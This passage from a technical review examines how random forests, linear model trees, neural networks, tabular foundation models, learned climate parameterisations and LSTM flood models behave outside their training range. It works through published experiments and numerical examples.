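Saturation can therefore begin well inside the training range. No threshold can lie beyond the edge of the data, and a tree may stop splitting on a variable long before that point. A flat stretch is not necessarily an error, since a star's mass may have little effect on the radius of such a planet. The experiment shows how the forest's prediction changes with the star's mass but does not measure its error, because nobody knows the radius the same planet would have around a heavier star. Ulmer-Moll and colleagues nevertheless consider estimates outside the sample unreliable. Four of the planets whose radii they wanted to predict were heavier than any in the training sample.

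### Adding a straight line to the forest

A tree model needs a slope to return 40 at x = 20, but a slope can also make a forecast worse. In the heating model, a line through the two days in the last leaf gives −20 at 30 °C, which increases the error from 38 units to 100.

The regression-enhanced random forest proposed by Zhang and colleagues first fits a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients that sets many of them to zero. A random forest then learns the lasso's errors, and the final prediction is the lasso's output plus the forest's. Far outside the data, the forest's output is constant, so the prediction continues along the lasso's line. If the analyst gives the lasso squared terms, as the team did for temperature and drought in the corn model, the prediction follows a parabola instead.

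The team ran 1,000 simulations for each of six set-ups. In three of them, one input was mostly below 0.6 in training and mostly above it in testing. The combined method had a lower error than the plain forest in all six set-ups, and a much lower one in those three. However, the output was a linear function of the shifted input in every simulation, so extending a straight line was bound to work well. A test on 1,030 concrete samples suited the method in a similar way. In one version, the team trained on cement-to-water ratios below 2 and tested on higher ones, and strength is roughly proportional to this ratio under an established engineering rule. The method also improved on the forest's corn forecasts.

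The size of the penalty determines how much of a trend the line captures and how much it leaves to the forest. Suppose the line for y = 2x has a slope of 1 instead of 2, and the forest is a single tree whose leaves each hold two neighbouring points. Their combined prediction is off by only 0.5 at the training points, but at x = 20 it is 29.5 instead of 40. The team chose the penalty by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data as a test. This measures accuracy inside the training range, where a poor split between line and forest may add little error.

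Forecasters use a similar approach for time series. They remove the trend and the seasonal pattern, apply boosting to what remains, and add the parts back together. März and Rasul (2024) argue in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* that this works poorly for series without a clear trend, and that separate trend models cannot share information between series. They instead use boosted trees to set the coefficients of a standard forecasting model. For example, the trees might output a coefficient of 1.05, meaning that a shop's sales next week are forecast to be 1.05 times this week's. The forecast can keep growing even after the coefficient levels off. If the coefficient stays at 1.05, a forecast that starts from 100 reaches 105 after one week and about 265 after 20. Any small error in the coefficient compounds in the same way.

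### Putting lines in the leaves

A linear model tree fits a regression in each leaf instead of taking the mean, but each line may depend on very few points. If noise changes the outputs at x = 9 and x = 10 from 18 and 20 to 17.5 and 20.5, a line through these two points predicts 50.5 at x = 20, while a single regression on all ten points still predicts about 40.1.

Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, found this problem in a tree that predicted professors' salaries at 694 US colleges. Two colleges essentially determined the upward turn of the fitted curve in one leaf. They also point out that a leaf can extrapolate even when the input is within the overall training range, because the leaf's own data may cover only part of its region.

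They tested four ways of limiting such predictions on 52 real datasets. Three keep the output within or near the range of the training outputs, and the fourth moves the input back to the edge of the leaf's data. The limits seldom increased the mean squared error, and never by more than one or two per cent. The limits helped most when the leaves contained cubic curves. For 46 of the datasets, the test points were a random half of the records, so few can have been far outside the training range. The results support limiting erratic leaves, but they don't show whether a limit would cut off a real trend.

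Later designs have such limits built in. Raymaekers, Rousseeuw and colleagues warn in *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) that linear model trees are more prone to extrapolation problems than ordinary ones, so they restrict their tree's predictions. The team later combined these trees into a forest called RaFFLE and tested it on 136 datasets in *A Powerful Random Forest Featuring Linear Extensions (RaFFLE)* (2025). For each dataset, they divided each method's R², a measure of how much of the variation in the outputs it explains, by the best method's R². This ratio averaged 0.99 for RaFFLE, 0.92 for an ordinary random forest and 0.90 for XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

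RaFFLE's lines improve its fit inside the data, but its score is not evidence of better extrapolation, because it was tested on randomly chosen fifths of each dataset. The method also keeps every tree's output within the range of the training outputs, which the team found safer and generally more accurate. Like an ordinary forest, it therefore cannot return more than 20 for y = 2x.

Numata and Tanaka (2020) tested extrapolation separately in *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees*. Their trees have linear leaves and partly random thresholds, and the ensemble normally returns the median of the trees' predictions. They predicted the water solubility of 1,290 compounds and used an outlier detector to identify test compounds unlike the training data. On these, the mean error was 0.63 on a logarithmic scale, not significantly different from a random forest's 0.66. The method did clearly better than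 the random forest on the least soluble compound, a polychlorinated biphenyl. The training data included 40 related compounds, whose solubility tended to fall as the number of chlorine atoms rose, and this compound continued the trend.

In *Extrapolated Random Tree for Regression*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2023) average the training outputs over smaller and smaller copies of the cell around an input, then estimate what the average would be at size zero. This improves accuracy for smooth functions within the region the data cover. Because the method extrapolates in cell size rather than in the input, it does not fix saturation outside that region.

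*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) gives each leaf a slope and a measure of uncertainty by putting a Gaussian process in it, a model that returns a variance with each prediction. Near the centre of the leaf's data the tree uses the ordinary mean, and farther away it gradually switches to the Gaussian process.

They trained it on 2x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise, with all inputs between 0 and 1, and tested it with inputs between 1.3 and 2. On the test inputs, its error was substantially lower than that of the same tree with constant leaves, and its reported uncertainty rose. The tree with constant leaves was bound to do badly in this test because, without noise, the training outputs cannot exceed 6, while the test outputs average 9.9. The new model also had the lower error on 14 of 20 real datasets, but the team chose one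 of its settings using the test data, which gave it an advantage.

The predictions of common Gaussian process models return to a preset average far from the data. If that average is constant, the forecast flattens out like a tree's, but with a larger stated uncertainty than an ordinary tree would give.

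## Laboratory tests of trained networks beyond their range

Laboratory tests can measure the distance at which the output of a trained ReLU network of ordinary size becomes linear, which the theorems about these networks do not give. The tests can do this because the experimenter chooses the true function and so knows the right answer for every input.

### How straight the predictions are

Xu and colleagues trained ReLU networks of two or four layers on functions of one, two or eight inputs. Each input stayed between −1 and 1 in training and went as far as 10 in testing. To measure how straight the networks' predictions were outside the training range, the team trained networks with more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings and tested each one along 5,000 random directions. In each direction they fitted a straight line to about 100 predictions, starting at the edge of the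 data and extending outward by ten times the training radius. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was above 0.99 in more than 96 per cent of cases.

The predictions are therefore nearly straight over long distances, but the same figures are weaker evidence for the team's conclusion that, along most directions, a network becomes linear immediately outside the data. With training data up to x = 1, the measured stretch runs from 1 to 11. A network whose slope tripled from 2 to 6 at x = 2 would still score 0.999 on that stretch, although it bends well outside the data. The parabola x² would score about 0.96. The team's plots of individual networks are better evidence because they show the bending stop close to the data.

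### Straight targets and curved ones

The same networks had large errors outside the training range when the true function was quadratic, a cosine or a square root. The team measured error as a percentage of the true value, which exaggerates the failure on the cosine because even a small error is a very large percentage wherever the cosine is close to zero. The networks would still fail on the cosine under other measures, since a straight line cannot follow a wave for long.

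The networks extrapolated linear targets well across many training settings. They could also extrapolate the sum of the inputs' absolute values, |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which is linear along every ray from the origin, but this depended more on the settings.

In tests on linear targets, the team trained networks with up to 32 inputs on values within 10 of zero and tested them on values as far out as 50. The error was small when the training data covered every direction from the origin. It was much larger when the team held one input at 0.1 throughout training or restricted some inputs to only positive or only negative values. The theorem on linear targets requires data in all directions, so one would expect this failure. The team also calculated the predictions of infinitely wide networks on 100 small training sets that exactly met the theory's strictest requirement, and the test error was zero to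 the precision of the computer.

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) repeated the comparison with polynomials. ReLU networks again had a much smaller extrapolation error on straight lines than on polynomials of degree two or three.

Changing the activation function changes which functions a network can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues trained networks with squaring units on quadratic functions between −1 and 1, and tested them up to 5. Two-layer networks extrapolated well, but four-layer networks did not, because squaring three times in a row produces polynomials of degree up to eight. Networks with tanh units extrapolated well on a tanh target, but that test was easy because the training data ran from −100 to 100 and tanh is within 1 per cent of its final value at 3. Outside the training range, the network only had to keep returning a constant that was common in the training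 data.

### Three networks trained on x²

*Exactness at Inference* compares ReLU, sigmoid and GELU activation functions in three networks trained on x² between −3 and 3. Each network had a single hidden layer of 64 units. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly inside the training range but diverged from it as soon as the range ended.

The slope of x² at x = 3 is 6, so the ReLU network continues roughly along the line 6x − 9. This line gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36, and 1,191 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000.

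In the sigmoid network, the units level off one after another beyond the training range, and the output settles near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are well above 9, the highest output in the training data, because some units are still changing at the edge of the training range. The network's output is bounded, but its error is not, although the paper describes it as bounded. The parabola keeps rising, so at x = 200 the sigmoid network's error is almost the full 40,000, more than either of the other two networks'.

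A GELU unit multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It returns 2.996 for z = 3 and −0.004 for z = −3. Although each unit is nearly flat for large negative inputs, the trained network's output grew in both directions, reaching about 1,100 at x = 200 and about 1,180 at x = −200. The true value at both points is 40,000.

This happens because the network contains units that face in opposite directions, some with positive input weights and some with negative ones. For two opposite units, the sum is

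GELU(x) + GELU(−x) = x·erf(x/√2),

where erf, the error function, goes from −1 far to the left to 1 far to the right. The sum therefore approaches |x|. In the trained network, 34 units had positive weights and 30 had negative ones. Together they gave a slope of 5.50 on the far right and −5.93 on the far left, and multiplying these slopes by 200 and −200 gives the measured values.

A parabola rises on both sides, so a good fit normally needs units of both kinds. The researchers trained 15 more networks with between 4 and 128 units, and 14 of them grew in both directions. The exception, a poor fit, had only positive weights and was flat on the left. The result matters for current models because transformers, the networks behind large language models, typically use GELU or similar functions.

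More data inside the training range would not have helped outside it. The researchers trained ReLU networks with 12 units on 5 to 150 points from the same parabola. With more points, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the gain came from putting the bends in better places, which training can do only where there are data.

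The best activation function depends on the target and how far the network extrapolates. Up to x = 6, the GELU network stayed closest to the parabola. For a curve that flattens, a saturating network can do better. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes networks that were trained on two years of consolidation, the slow settling of ground under a load, and then predicted up to year ten. Networks with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid units all fitted the first two years to within about 3 mm. Over the later years, the ReLU network had a root-mean-square error of 104 mm because its predicted settlement kept growing in a straight line. The tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early and had errors of 32 mm.

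### A corner inside the data

As a control, *Exactness at Inference* uses |x|, which is two straight pieces that meet at zero. Two ReLU units can represent it exactly, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The paper reports that a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero continues |x| outside that interval with essentially zero error. It gives no figure for the error, which depends on the distance from zero. For example, a slope that is wrong by 1 per cent produces an error of 2 at x = 200. Even so, the large contrast with x² suggests that the network fails on the parabola because of the target's shape, not because of poor training or too little data.

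Even when the target is made of straight pieces, the training data must include every corner for the network to extrapolate correctly. The paper's example is a sawtooth with fifty teeth. A large enough ReLU network can represent all fifty, but one trained on three teeth will not produce the other forty-seven. The winter records also miss the corners of the town's demand curve.

### Image and text networks that move towards a constant

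Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that the predictions of larger image and text networks often moved towards one fixed answer as the inputs became less like the training data. This result seems to contradict straight-line growth.

That answer was usually close to the best constant, which is the single answer that gives the lowest average training error if the network ignores its input. For squared error, the best constant is the average training output. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, it is the share of each class in the training data, or 10 per cent each for ten equally common classes. Average demand in the winter records is 70 units, so a network that reverted to the best constant would forecast 70 for every unfamiliar day. That is 10 units too low at 30 °C and 30 too high at 20 °C.

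The team used eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions, as well as product reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred and noisy pictures, sketches, images of patients from other countries and reviews by other customers. The team measured how unfamiliar a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. Scores ranged from 0.5, when the classifier could not tell the two apart, to 1, when it always could. As the score rose, the networks' predictions came closer to the best constant, under three measures of training error.

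A shrinking of all outputs towards zero cannot fully explain this pattern, because some of the networks predicted both a value and a margin of uncertainty, and the margin grew on unfamiliar inputs. The evidence from product reviews is weaker than the rest because the team kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the network had misclassified, in order to make the shift larger. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the predictions closer to the constant.

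### Why the constants take over

Features are the values that a layer receives from the previous layer. Kang and colleagues found that trained weights respond mainly to the few combinations of features that the training data produce.

Suppose a layer computes 5a + 0b + 1 from two features a and b. A familiar input with a = 2 and b = 0 gives 11. An unfamiliar input with a = 0.2 and b = 2 gives only 2, half of it from the bias, although its features are just as large overall. If the same thing happens in several layers, the network's output depends little on the input and mostly on the biases. The team checked this by replacing the features at a late layer with zeros, and the output came close to the best constant.

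They also proved a related result for deep, wide ReLU networks that sort inputs into two classes. If an input's features at any layer lie outside one narrow direction, the final output is small. The team hypothesizes that unfamiliar inputs have such features, but the theorem does not establish this.

One exception to the pattern came from adversarial images of handwritten digits, which had been altered slightly to mislead a network. On these images, the features grew and the predictions moved away from the constant. Another exception came from a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the pictures were blurred, but away from it, towards higher ages, as the team added more impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels. The team suggests that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

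### Making the default answer a cautious one

Kang and colleagues used this tendency to make a classifier abstain on unusual inputs. They gave 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network learned to predict the reward for each option rather than the class, and the system chose the option with the highest predicted reward.

With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 points on average. The best constant prediction is therefore a reward of −3.5 for every class and 0 for refusing, so a network that reverts to it refuses. On four image datasets, the reward-predicting system refused more often as the images became less familiar. An ordinary classifier, trained to predict the best option directly, could also refuse but almost never did, because refusing was never the best option in its training data. The two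 systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the classifier earned much less on the least familiar ones.

The refusal is a fallback inside the network, and it works only if the predictions revert to the constant. On inputs like the adversarial digits, where they moved away from it, nothing would trigger a refusal. The team does not present this fallback as the best available method.

### Growing outputs and constant outputs

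*Exactness at Inference* argues that each result is correct for a different kind of network. Outputs grow without limit in networks that have few inputs, return an unrestricted number and use no normalisation. They approach a constant in networks with many inputs, especially if normalisation or a softmax bounds the values. The number of inputs, the type of output and the use of normalisation each explain part of the difference.

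A softmax keeps confidence between 0 and 1, but confidence can still settle at the wrong value. Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up almost any input pushes a ReLU classifier's confidence towards 1, which is usually far from the best constant prediction.

Layer normalisation does not cause the reversion in these experiments, although it can stop straight-line growth by fixing the size of the values inside the network however large the input is. Kang and colleagues compared small image networks with layer normalisation, with batch normalisation (which rescales values using averages over many examples) and with neither. On rotated and noisy pictures, the features shrank similarly in all three.

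How data can be unfamiliar to a network depends on the number of inputs. If a network has one input and an unbroken training range, unfamiliar values must lie above or below that range. A picture has thousands of inputs, and its pattern can be new even when every pixel has an ordinary brightness. Kang and colleagues tested new patterns and did not scale pixel values beyond the training range.

This difference between a new pattern and a larger value may explain more than the number of inputs does. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output. An unfamiliar pattern might produce an output of 0.1, but the same pattern a thousand times larger would produce 100. The theorem of Kang and colleagues excludes this case by limiting the size of the inputs. The same network can therefore show both reversion and straight-line growth, depending on how the input changes.

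*Exactness at Inference* adds that a plausible constant may be a more dangerous failure than a visibly diverging line, because it arouses less suspicion. The danger is greatest when the model returns a single number. By contrast, if a classifier reverts to 10 per cent for each of ten classes, its low confidence warns the user.

### Tests of tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model learns in advance from a very large number of datasets. A user then gives it a table of examples and some new rows, and it predicts the outputs for those rows without further training. The best-known one is TabPFN, a transformer whose second version learned from about 130 million artificial datasets.

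Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, gave this version 11 or 31 noisy points between −1 and 1 and asked for predictions between −4.5 and 4.5. Outside the data, its predictions stayed roughly level with the last output it had been given, like those of a tree ensemble, although it is a neural network.

TabPFN also returns an interval that should contain the new observation 95 per cent of the time. When the true function was a straight line, the intervals outside the data contained between 93 and 98 per cent of observations. They were more than ten times as wide as the intervals inside the data, which reflected the greater uncertainty there. When the true function was x², they contained only 43 to 68 per cent. These intervals were even wider, but still too narrow for a curve that reaches 20 at x = 4.5.

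*From Tables to Time* (2025), which adapts the same version to forecasting, found that its predictions stay within or close to the range of the outputs it has been given. The paper attributes this to the artificial datasets used in training. Each was split at random into examples and questions, so the answers rarely lay outside the range of the examples. If this explanation is right, how a network extrapolates depends on the tasks it was trained on, which a developer can change, as well as on the shape of its units.

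A newer version does better, at least by one measure. *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 school mathematics problems into tables in which a program computes every answer. One illustrative rule calculates the final cost from a price, a discount and a tax rate, so 125 dollars with a 20 per cent discount and 8 per cent tax becomes 108 dollars. The models were given the 102 rows with the lowest answers and had to predict the answers for the 26 rows with the highest. For comparison, the team also split the rows at random. A prediction counted as exact if it was right after rounding to a whole number.

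| Method | Exact answers, random rows | Exact answers, highest rows | Median R², highest rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabPFN v2 | 25.3% | 3.8% | −1.34 |
| TabM, a neural network | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
| XGBoost | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Highest training answer, repeated | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |
| Polynomial of degree two | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |

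A negative R² means that a method did worse than always guessing the average of the correct answers. Of the nine tabular models in the study, only TabPFN v2.5 had a positive median R² on the highest rows. It followed the upward trend but rarely found the exact value, and in 70 of the 100 tables it got no answer right. Raising the number of rows from 128 to 2,048 increased its share of exact answers by 22.5 percentage points on the random rows but by only 0.4 on the highest ones.

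The tree ensembles scored lower than even a baseline that always predicts the highest answer in the training data. This was also true of the boosted trees, although they can predict values above that answer for new combinations of inputs.

The benchmark mostly tests new combinations of inputs. About 96 per cent of the highest rows had an answer above every training answer, but in 82 per cent of them each original input was inside its own training range. For example, a high price and a low discount might each appear in the training rows, but never together. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about what TabPFN v2.5 does when a single input goes far outside its range. The test between −4.5 and 4.5 measured this for version 2. TabPFN's developers have since released TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5, which neither study tested.

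A polynomial of degree two, fitted only to the same rows, got 38 per cent of the highest answers exactly right, so the low scores are not due to missing information. The polynomial succeeded on these because many of the problems involve only adding and multiplying a few quantities.

### What a known function cannot test

The experimenter's choice of function decides much of the result. Aguilar and colleagues illustrate this with sin(x) and a polynomial that approximates it near zero:

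x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

Between −π and π, the sine and the polynomial never differ by more than 0.007, so a modest amount of noise makes their data impossible to tell apart. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A model that continued along the polynomial would fail a test based on the sine and pass one based on the polynomial, even though the training data would be practically the same in both cases. The score measures how well the model's way of continuing suits the function the experimenter picked, but not how often real processes resemble that function.

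These tests also keep the rule fixed while the inputs change. Kang and colleagues define their setting as covariate shift, and a network trained on x² is still tested against x² at x = 200. If the true function changed at x = 10, a ReLU network that continued |x| perfectly would be wrong beyond that point, and no experiment with a fixed function can measure that error.

Most of the tests with simple formulas use cleaner data than forecasters have. Xu and colleagues gave each network 20,000 noise-free examples of a curved function, or 10,000 of a linear one, spread evenly over the training range. If the examples near the edge of the range are few or noisy, a network may continue past the edge at the wrong slope. Its error then grows with distance from the range, even if the true function is a straight line.

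## Climate and flood simulations pushed into new conditions

The laboratory tests used simple formulas, but physical simulators can provide reference answers for far more complicated systems, such as the atmosphere. Researchers can simulate a climate 4 °C warmer than today's and compare the results with the predictions of a neural network trained only on today's climate. The comparison measures how far the network departs from the simulator, which may itself be wrong about a warmer world.

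### Learned models inside a climate model

A climate model divides the atmosphere into a grid of columns, often 50 to 200 km wide, and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air moves between them. Clouds may be only a few hundred metres across, too small for the grid, but they carry heat and moisture upwards and produce rain. Climate models therefore include parameterisations, which estimate the combined effect of these small processes from the average state of a column. For example, a parameterisation of convection (the rising of warm, moist air) takes the temperature and humidity at each height and might return a heating rate of 2 °C per day halfway up the column and a drying rate near the ground.

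A learned parameterisation uses a neural network or a tree ensemble to estimate the heating and drying in each atmospheric column. It learns from a simulation with a finer grid or from a conventional parameterisation. Once it is part of a climate model, its output affects its own next input, because the model applies the heating and drying to each column and then calls the parameterisation again, typically 10 to 30 minutes later in simulated time. A small error can therefore push a column towards states that the training data do not contain. Offline tests use stored inputs, so they cannot reveal this problem.

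### Two early tests of warming

In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a nine-layer network of leaky ReLU units on one simulated year. The simulated planet had no land and no seasons, and the climate model ran a small cloud simulation inside every column of the atmosphere. The network took 94 numbers describing a column and returned 65, mostly heating and moistening rates at 30 heights. It replaced both the cloud simulations and the radiation calculation. The combined model ran stably for years and closely reproduced the original climate, including its heaviest rain.

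The team then warmed the whole sea surface in steps of 1 K (equal to 1 °C), up to 4 K. At +4 K, the band of strong heating over the tropical rain belt blurred, and unrealistic patterns developed in and above the lowest layer of air. A network trained only on the +4 K climate did well at the equator of the original climate but failed at the poles, which were colder than in its training data. A network trained on half a year from each climate worked in both and at the steps in between. The networks could therefore interpolate between two climates but not extrapolate far beyond one.

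The error depends on more than the size of the warming. In another test, the team warmed one side of the tropical ocean by up to 3 K and cooled the other. The network trained on the original climate still kept average temperatures in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, within 1 K of the simulator's.

These experiments test only covariate shift, because they warmed the sea surface but left the equations governing the clouds unchanged. Real warming would also involve more carbon dioxide, which is not among the network's inputs. The same column of air would then lose heat at a different rate, so the rule linking inputs to outputs would change too.

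O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest of ten trees to imitate a conventional convection scheme, then used it in place of that scheme in a simplified climate model, again without land or seasons. The conventional scheme's output depends only on a column's temperature, humidity and surface pressure, and its rule is the same in every climate. The experiment therefore isolates covariate shift, and the correct output is known exactly. It cannot show whether the conventional scheme describes real convection correctly.

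The warm climate was 6.5 K warmer on average than the control climate. A random forest trained only on the control climate had no skill in the warm one within about 25° of the equator. The climate model, run with this forest, produced changes in tropical and subtropical rainfall that were wrong and much too large. These errors occurred even though the forest cannot predict heating and drying rates outside the range of its training outputs.

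A forest trained only on the warm climate captured the difference between the two climates well. O'Gorman and Dwyer explain that the tropics of the control climate resemble places farther from the equator in the warm climate, which have a similar surface temperature and similarly deep convection. The warm climate's training data therefore already include suitable examples. A forest trained on the control climate has no such examples for the warm climate's tropics, because nowhere in the control climate is as hot.

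They checked this explanation by training a forest only on the parts of the warm climate more than 25° from the equator. It predicted the tropics of the control climate well but failed in the tropics of the warm climate. So for most of the planet, going from the warm climate to the cooler control climate did not require extrapolation.

The forest trained on the warm climate predicted poorly only near the poles, where this mattered little because convection is weak. Rasp and colleagues' network failed more seriously there, possibly because it also calculated radiation, which matters at every latitude.

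### Why the forest kept running

Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, trained a random forest and a two-layer ReLU network on the same data from a simulation with a 3 km grid and realistic land and mountains. In offline tests, the network explained more of the variation than the forest at every height. They then coupled each to a model with a 200 km grid and ran a ten-day forecast. The run with the network crashed after about seven days, while the one with the forest finished.

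According to the team, the simulation crashed because feedback between the learned model and the physical one quickly produced columns unlike any in the training data, a covariate shift created by the simulation itself. New weather cannot explain the crash, because the ten days fell within the period that the training data covered. The forest was probably more robust because its predictions are averages of training outputs and so stay within their range, whereas a network's predictions can go beyond it.

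As a hypothetical example, suppose errors have made a column of air 1 K warmer than any in the training data, and a ReLU network extrapolates linearly, adding 0.5 K of heating per day for each extra degree. If nothing else cools the column, the excess grows by half each day and reaches 17 K after seven days. A random forest instead repeats the heating rate it learned at the edge of the data. If that rate is 0.5 K per day, the excess reaches 4.5 K after seven days.

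The forest's error still grows, because limiting the heating rate does not limit the temperature. In the experiment, the atmosphere in the forest's run gradually became too dry. This kind of error can be harder to notice than a crash, because the forest can keep returning ordinary-looking rates while the climate drifts.

Brenowitz and colleagues did not test their explanation by limiting the network's output and repeating the run. Unlimited output does not always cause a crash, since the network of Rasp and colleagues remained stable in a 50-year simulation. Until it crashed, the run with Brenowitz's network best predicted the height of the 500-millibar pressure level, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. A run with conventional parameterisations drifted less than either learned version, but its forecasts had larger errors for up to five days.

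### Newer models in a warmer climate

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, trained a network while it was coupled to the physical part of the model, so training could correct errors that built up over several simulated days. The combined model, NeuralGCM, learned from a detailed reconstruction of past weather instead of a simulation.

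When the team warmed the sea surface by 1 or 2 K, temperatures and winds changed broadly as they did in a conventional climate model, except that tropical winds changed in the opposite direction. At +4 K the response was unrealistic. The global temperature also drifted in all the warmed runs, most clearly at +4 K.

Of eight runs at each level of warming, six completed 34 years at +1 K, six at +2 K and four at +4 K. This is weak evidence that warming causes crashes, because only 22 of 37 runs with historical sea temperatures completed 40 years.

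The sea temperatures again produce a covariate shift, but the comparison is harder to interpret than O'Gorman and Dwyer's. NeuralGCM was trained on real weather, and nobody has observed the atmosphere at +4 K, so the team had to compare NeuralGCM with other climate models. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in those models.

Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, report a milder failure at +4 K. In a model with land and seasons, they used neural networks only for the heating and moistening from deep convection, the kind that produces thunderstorms. One ReLU network estimates whether deep convection is active in a column, as it is about 10 per cent of the time. If it is active, another network calculates the heating and moistening rates.

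The networks learned from one simulated year of the present climate, and the coupled model ran stably for five years at +4 K. The root-mean-square error in its map of average rainfall was 0.976 mm per day, 50 per cent higher than the 0.651 in the present climate. Using relative humidity as an input instead of the absolute amount of water reduced the error at +4 K to 0.845, because relative humidity has a similar range in both climates. But this version was less accurate on solar radiation at the top of the atmosphere.

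This again tests covariate shift, and the model's conventional convection scheme supplies the right answer. The result does not show that networks have generally overcome the failure that Rasp and colleagues found, because their network replaced the radiation calculation and all the small-scale processes, while this one replaced only one process. Germain and colleagues caution that stability is not guaranteed if networks replace more of the model. Seasons may also have helped this network by widening the range of its training data.

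Networks trained on the +4 K climate worked better in the present climate than networks trained on the present climate did at +4 K. O'Gorman and Dwyer had found the same asymmetry with a random forest. Since it appears with both kinds of model, it probably comes from the climates and not from how either model extrapolates.

### A ceiling on predicted floods

Flood forecasters often use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the weather one day at a time and keeps a running memory. In *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks*, Baste, Klotz and colleagues (2025) trained five LSTMs on ten years of records from 196 Swiss catchments, each the area of land that drains to a given point on a river. They measured river flow in millimetres per day, the depth of water if the day's flow were spread over the whole catchment, so that it could be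 compared directly with rainfall.

Each LSTM had 64 units, and each unit updates its memory c and its output h once a day:

c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate i sets how much new information enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory the unit passes on. All three are between 0 and 1, and the new information, g, is between −1 and 1. The gates and g depend on the day's weather and the previous day's outputs. The predicted flow is a weighted sum of the 64 values of h, plus a constant.

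Because every h is between −1 and 1, the flow cannot exceed the constant plus the sum of the weights' absolute values. For example, with two units, weights of 10 and −5 and a constant of 2, the ceiling is 17. The ceiling for the Swiss LSTMs averaged 73 mm per day, below the largest flow in their training data, which was 183 mm per day during a flood in August 2005.

To test the LSTMs, the team chose 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments and replaced the recorded rain with synthetic storms. The storms lasted one, three or five days and were of a size that Swiss meteorologists expect at a given place once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The LSTMs predicted a flow of at most 60 mm per day, after a one-day storm of 304 mm. Even 1,000 mm of rain per day for three or five days did not produce a higher prediction.

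### How the gates hold back the rain

The ceiling of 73 does not explain why the predictions stopped at 60. Since i and g are each at most 1, a unit's memory can gain no more than 1 in a day, however hard it rains. A memory that starts at zero can therefore reach only 1 in one day, and tanh(1) is 0.76. The team counted a unit as saturated once tanh(c) reached 0.9 in either direction, which requires a memory of about 1.47 and so takes at least two days starting from zero.

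The experiment's counts of saturated units are consistent with this limit. At the Pollegio-Campagna gauge, Baste and colleagues found that at most 32 of the 64 units saturated in a one-day storm, whether it was a 50-year or a 300-year storm. Up to 52 saturated in three-day storms. So during the one-day storms, many units could still have responded to more rain.

A gate can also close as the rain increases. For example, an input gate might equal 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is 2 minus 0.05 times the day's rain in millimetres. This gate is at 0.73 for 20 mm of rain but only 0.05 for 100 mm, so the larger storm adds almost nothing to the unit's memory. Baste and colleagues found that in most of the one-day storms, the input gate kept the extra rain out of the memory or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier information.

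### Why the ceiling is below the recorded floods

A random forest cannot predict more than its largest training output, but this LSTM's ceiling was only 40 per cent of the largest output in its training data. The weights set this ceiling, and nothing in the LSTM's design prevented training from making them larger. However, only 66 days in the training data, about 0.01 per cent, had flows above 73 mm per day.

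Baste and colleagues suggest several reasons why the LSTM did not fit those days in training. Training on squared error can make a model underestimate rare extremes, and the records are noisy. In large floods, water may also start running over the surface instead of through the ground, and learning this different process could make the LSTM worse on ordinary days. The experiments could not separate these causes. Part of the failure is not extrapolation, because the LSTM could not reproduce floods in its training data.

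Larger networks and more data raised the limits, as the table shows in millimetres per day.

| LSTM | Ceiling | Highest prediction in storm tests | Highest flow in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 units, Swiss data | 73 | 60 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss data | 120 | 75 | 183 |
| 256 units, Swiss and US data | 194 | 110 | 299 |

Giving the largest errors extra weight in training raised the 64-unit ceiling to about 101, but the highest predictions did not rise as much, and accuracy on ordinary flows fell. A newer type of LSTM, with exponential functions in its input and forget gates, had a lower ceiling of about 66. It includes a step that keeps the values in a manageable range, which also causes a form of saturation.

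### A hybrid with water stores

The team compared the LSTM with a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a simple physical model of the catchment. The physical part tracks water through stores such as snow and soil. Some stores release water in proportion to their contents, so doubling the contents doubles the outflow. The hybrid's LSTM also saturates, but this limits only the parameters, not the amount of water in the stores.

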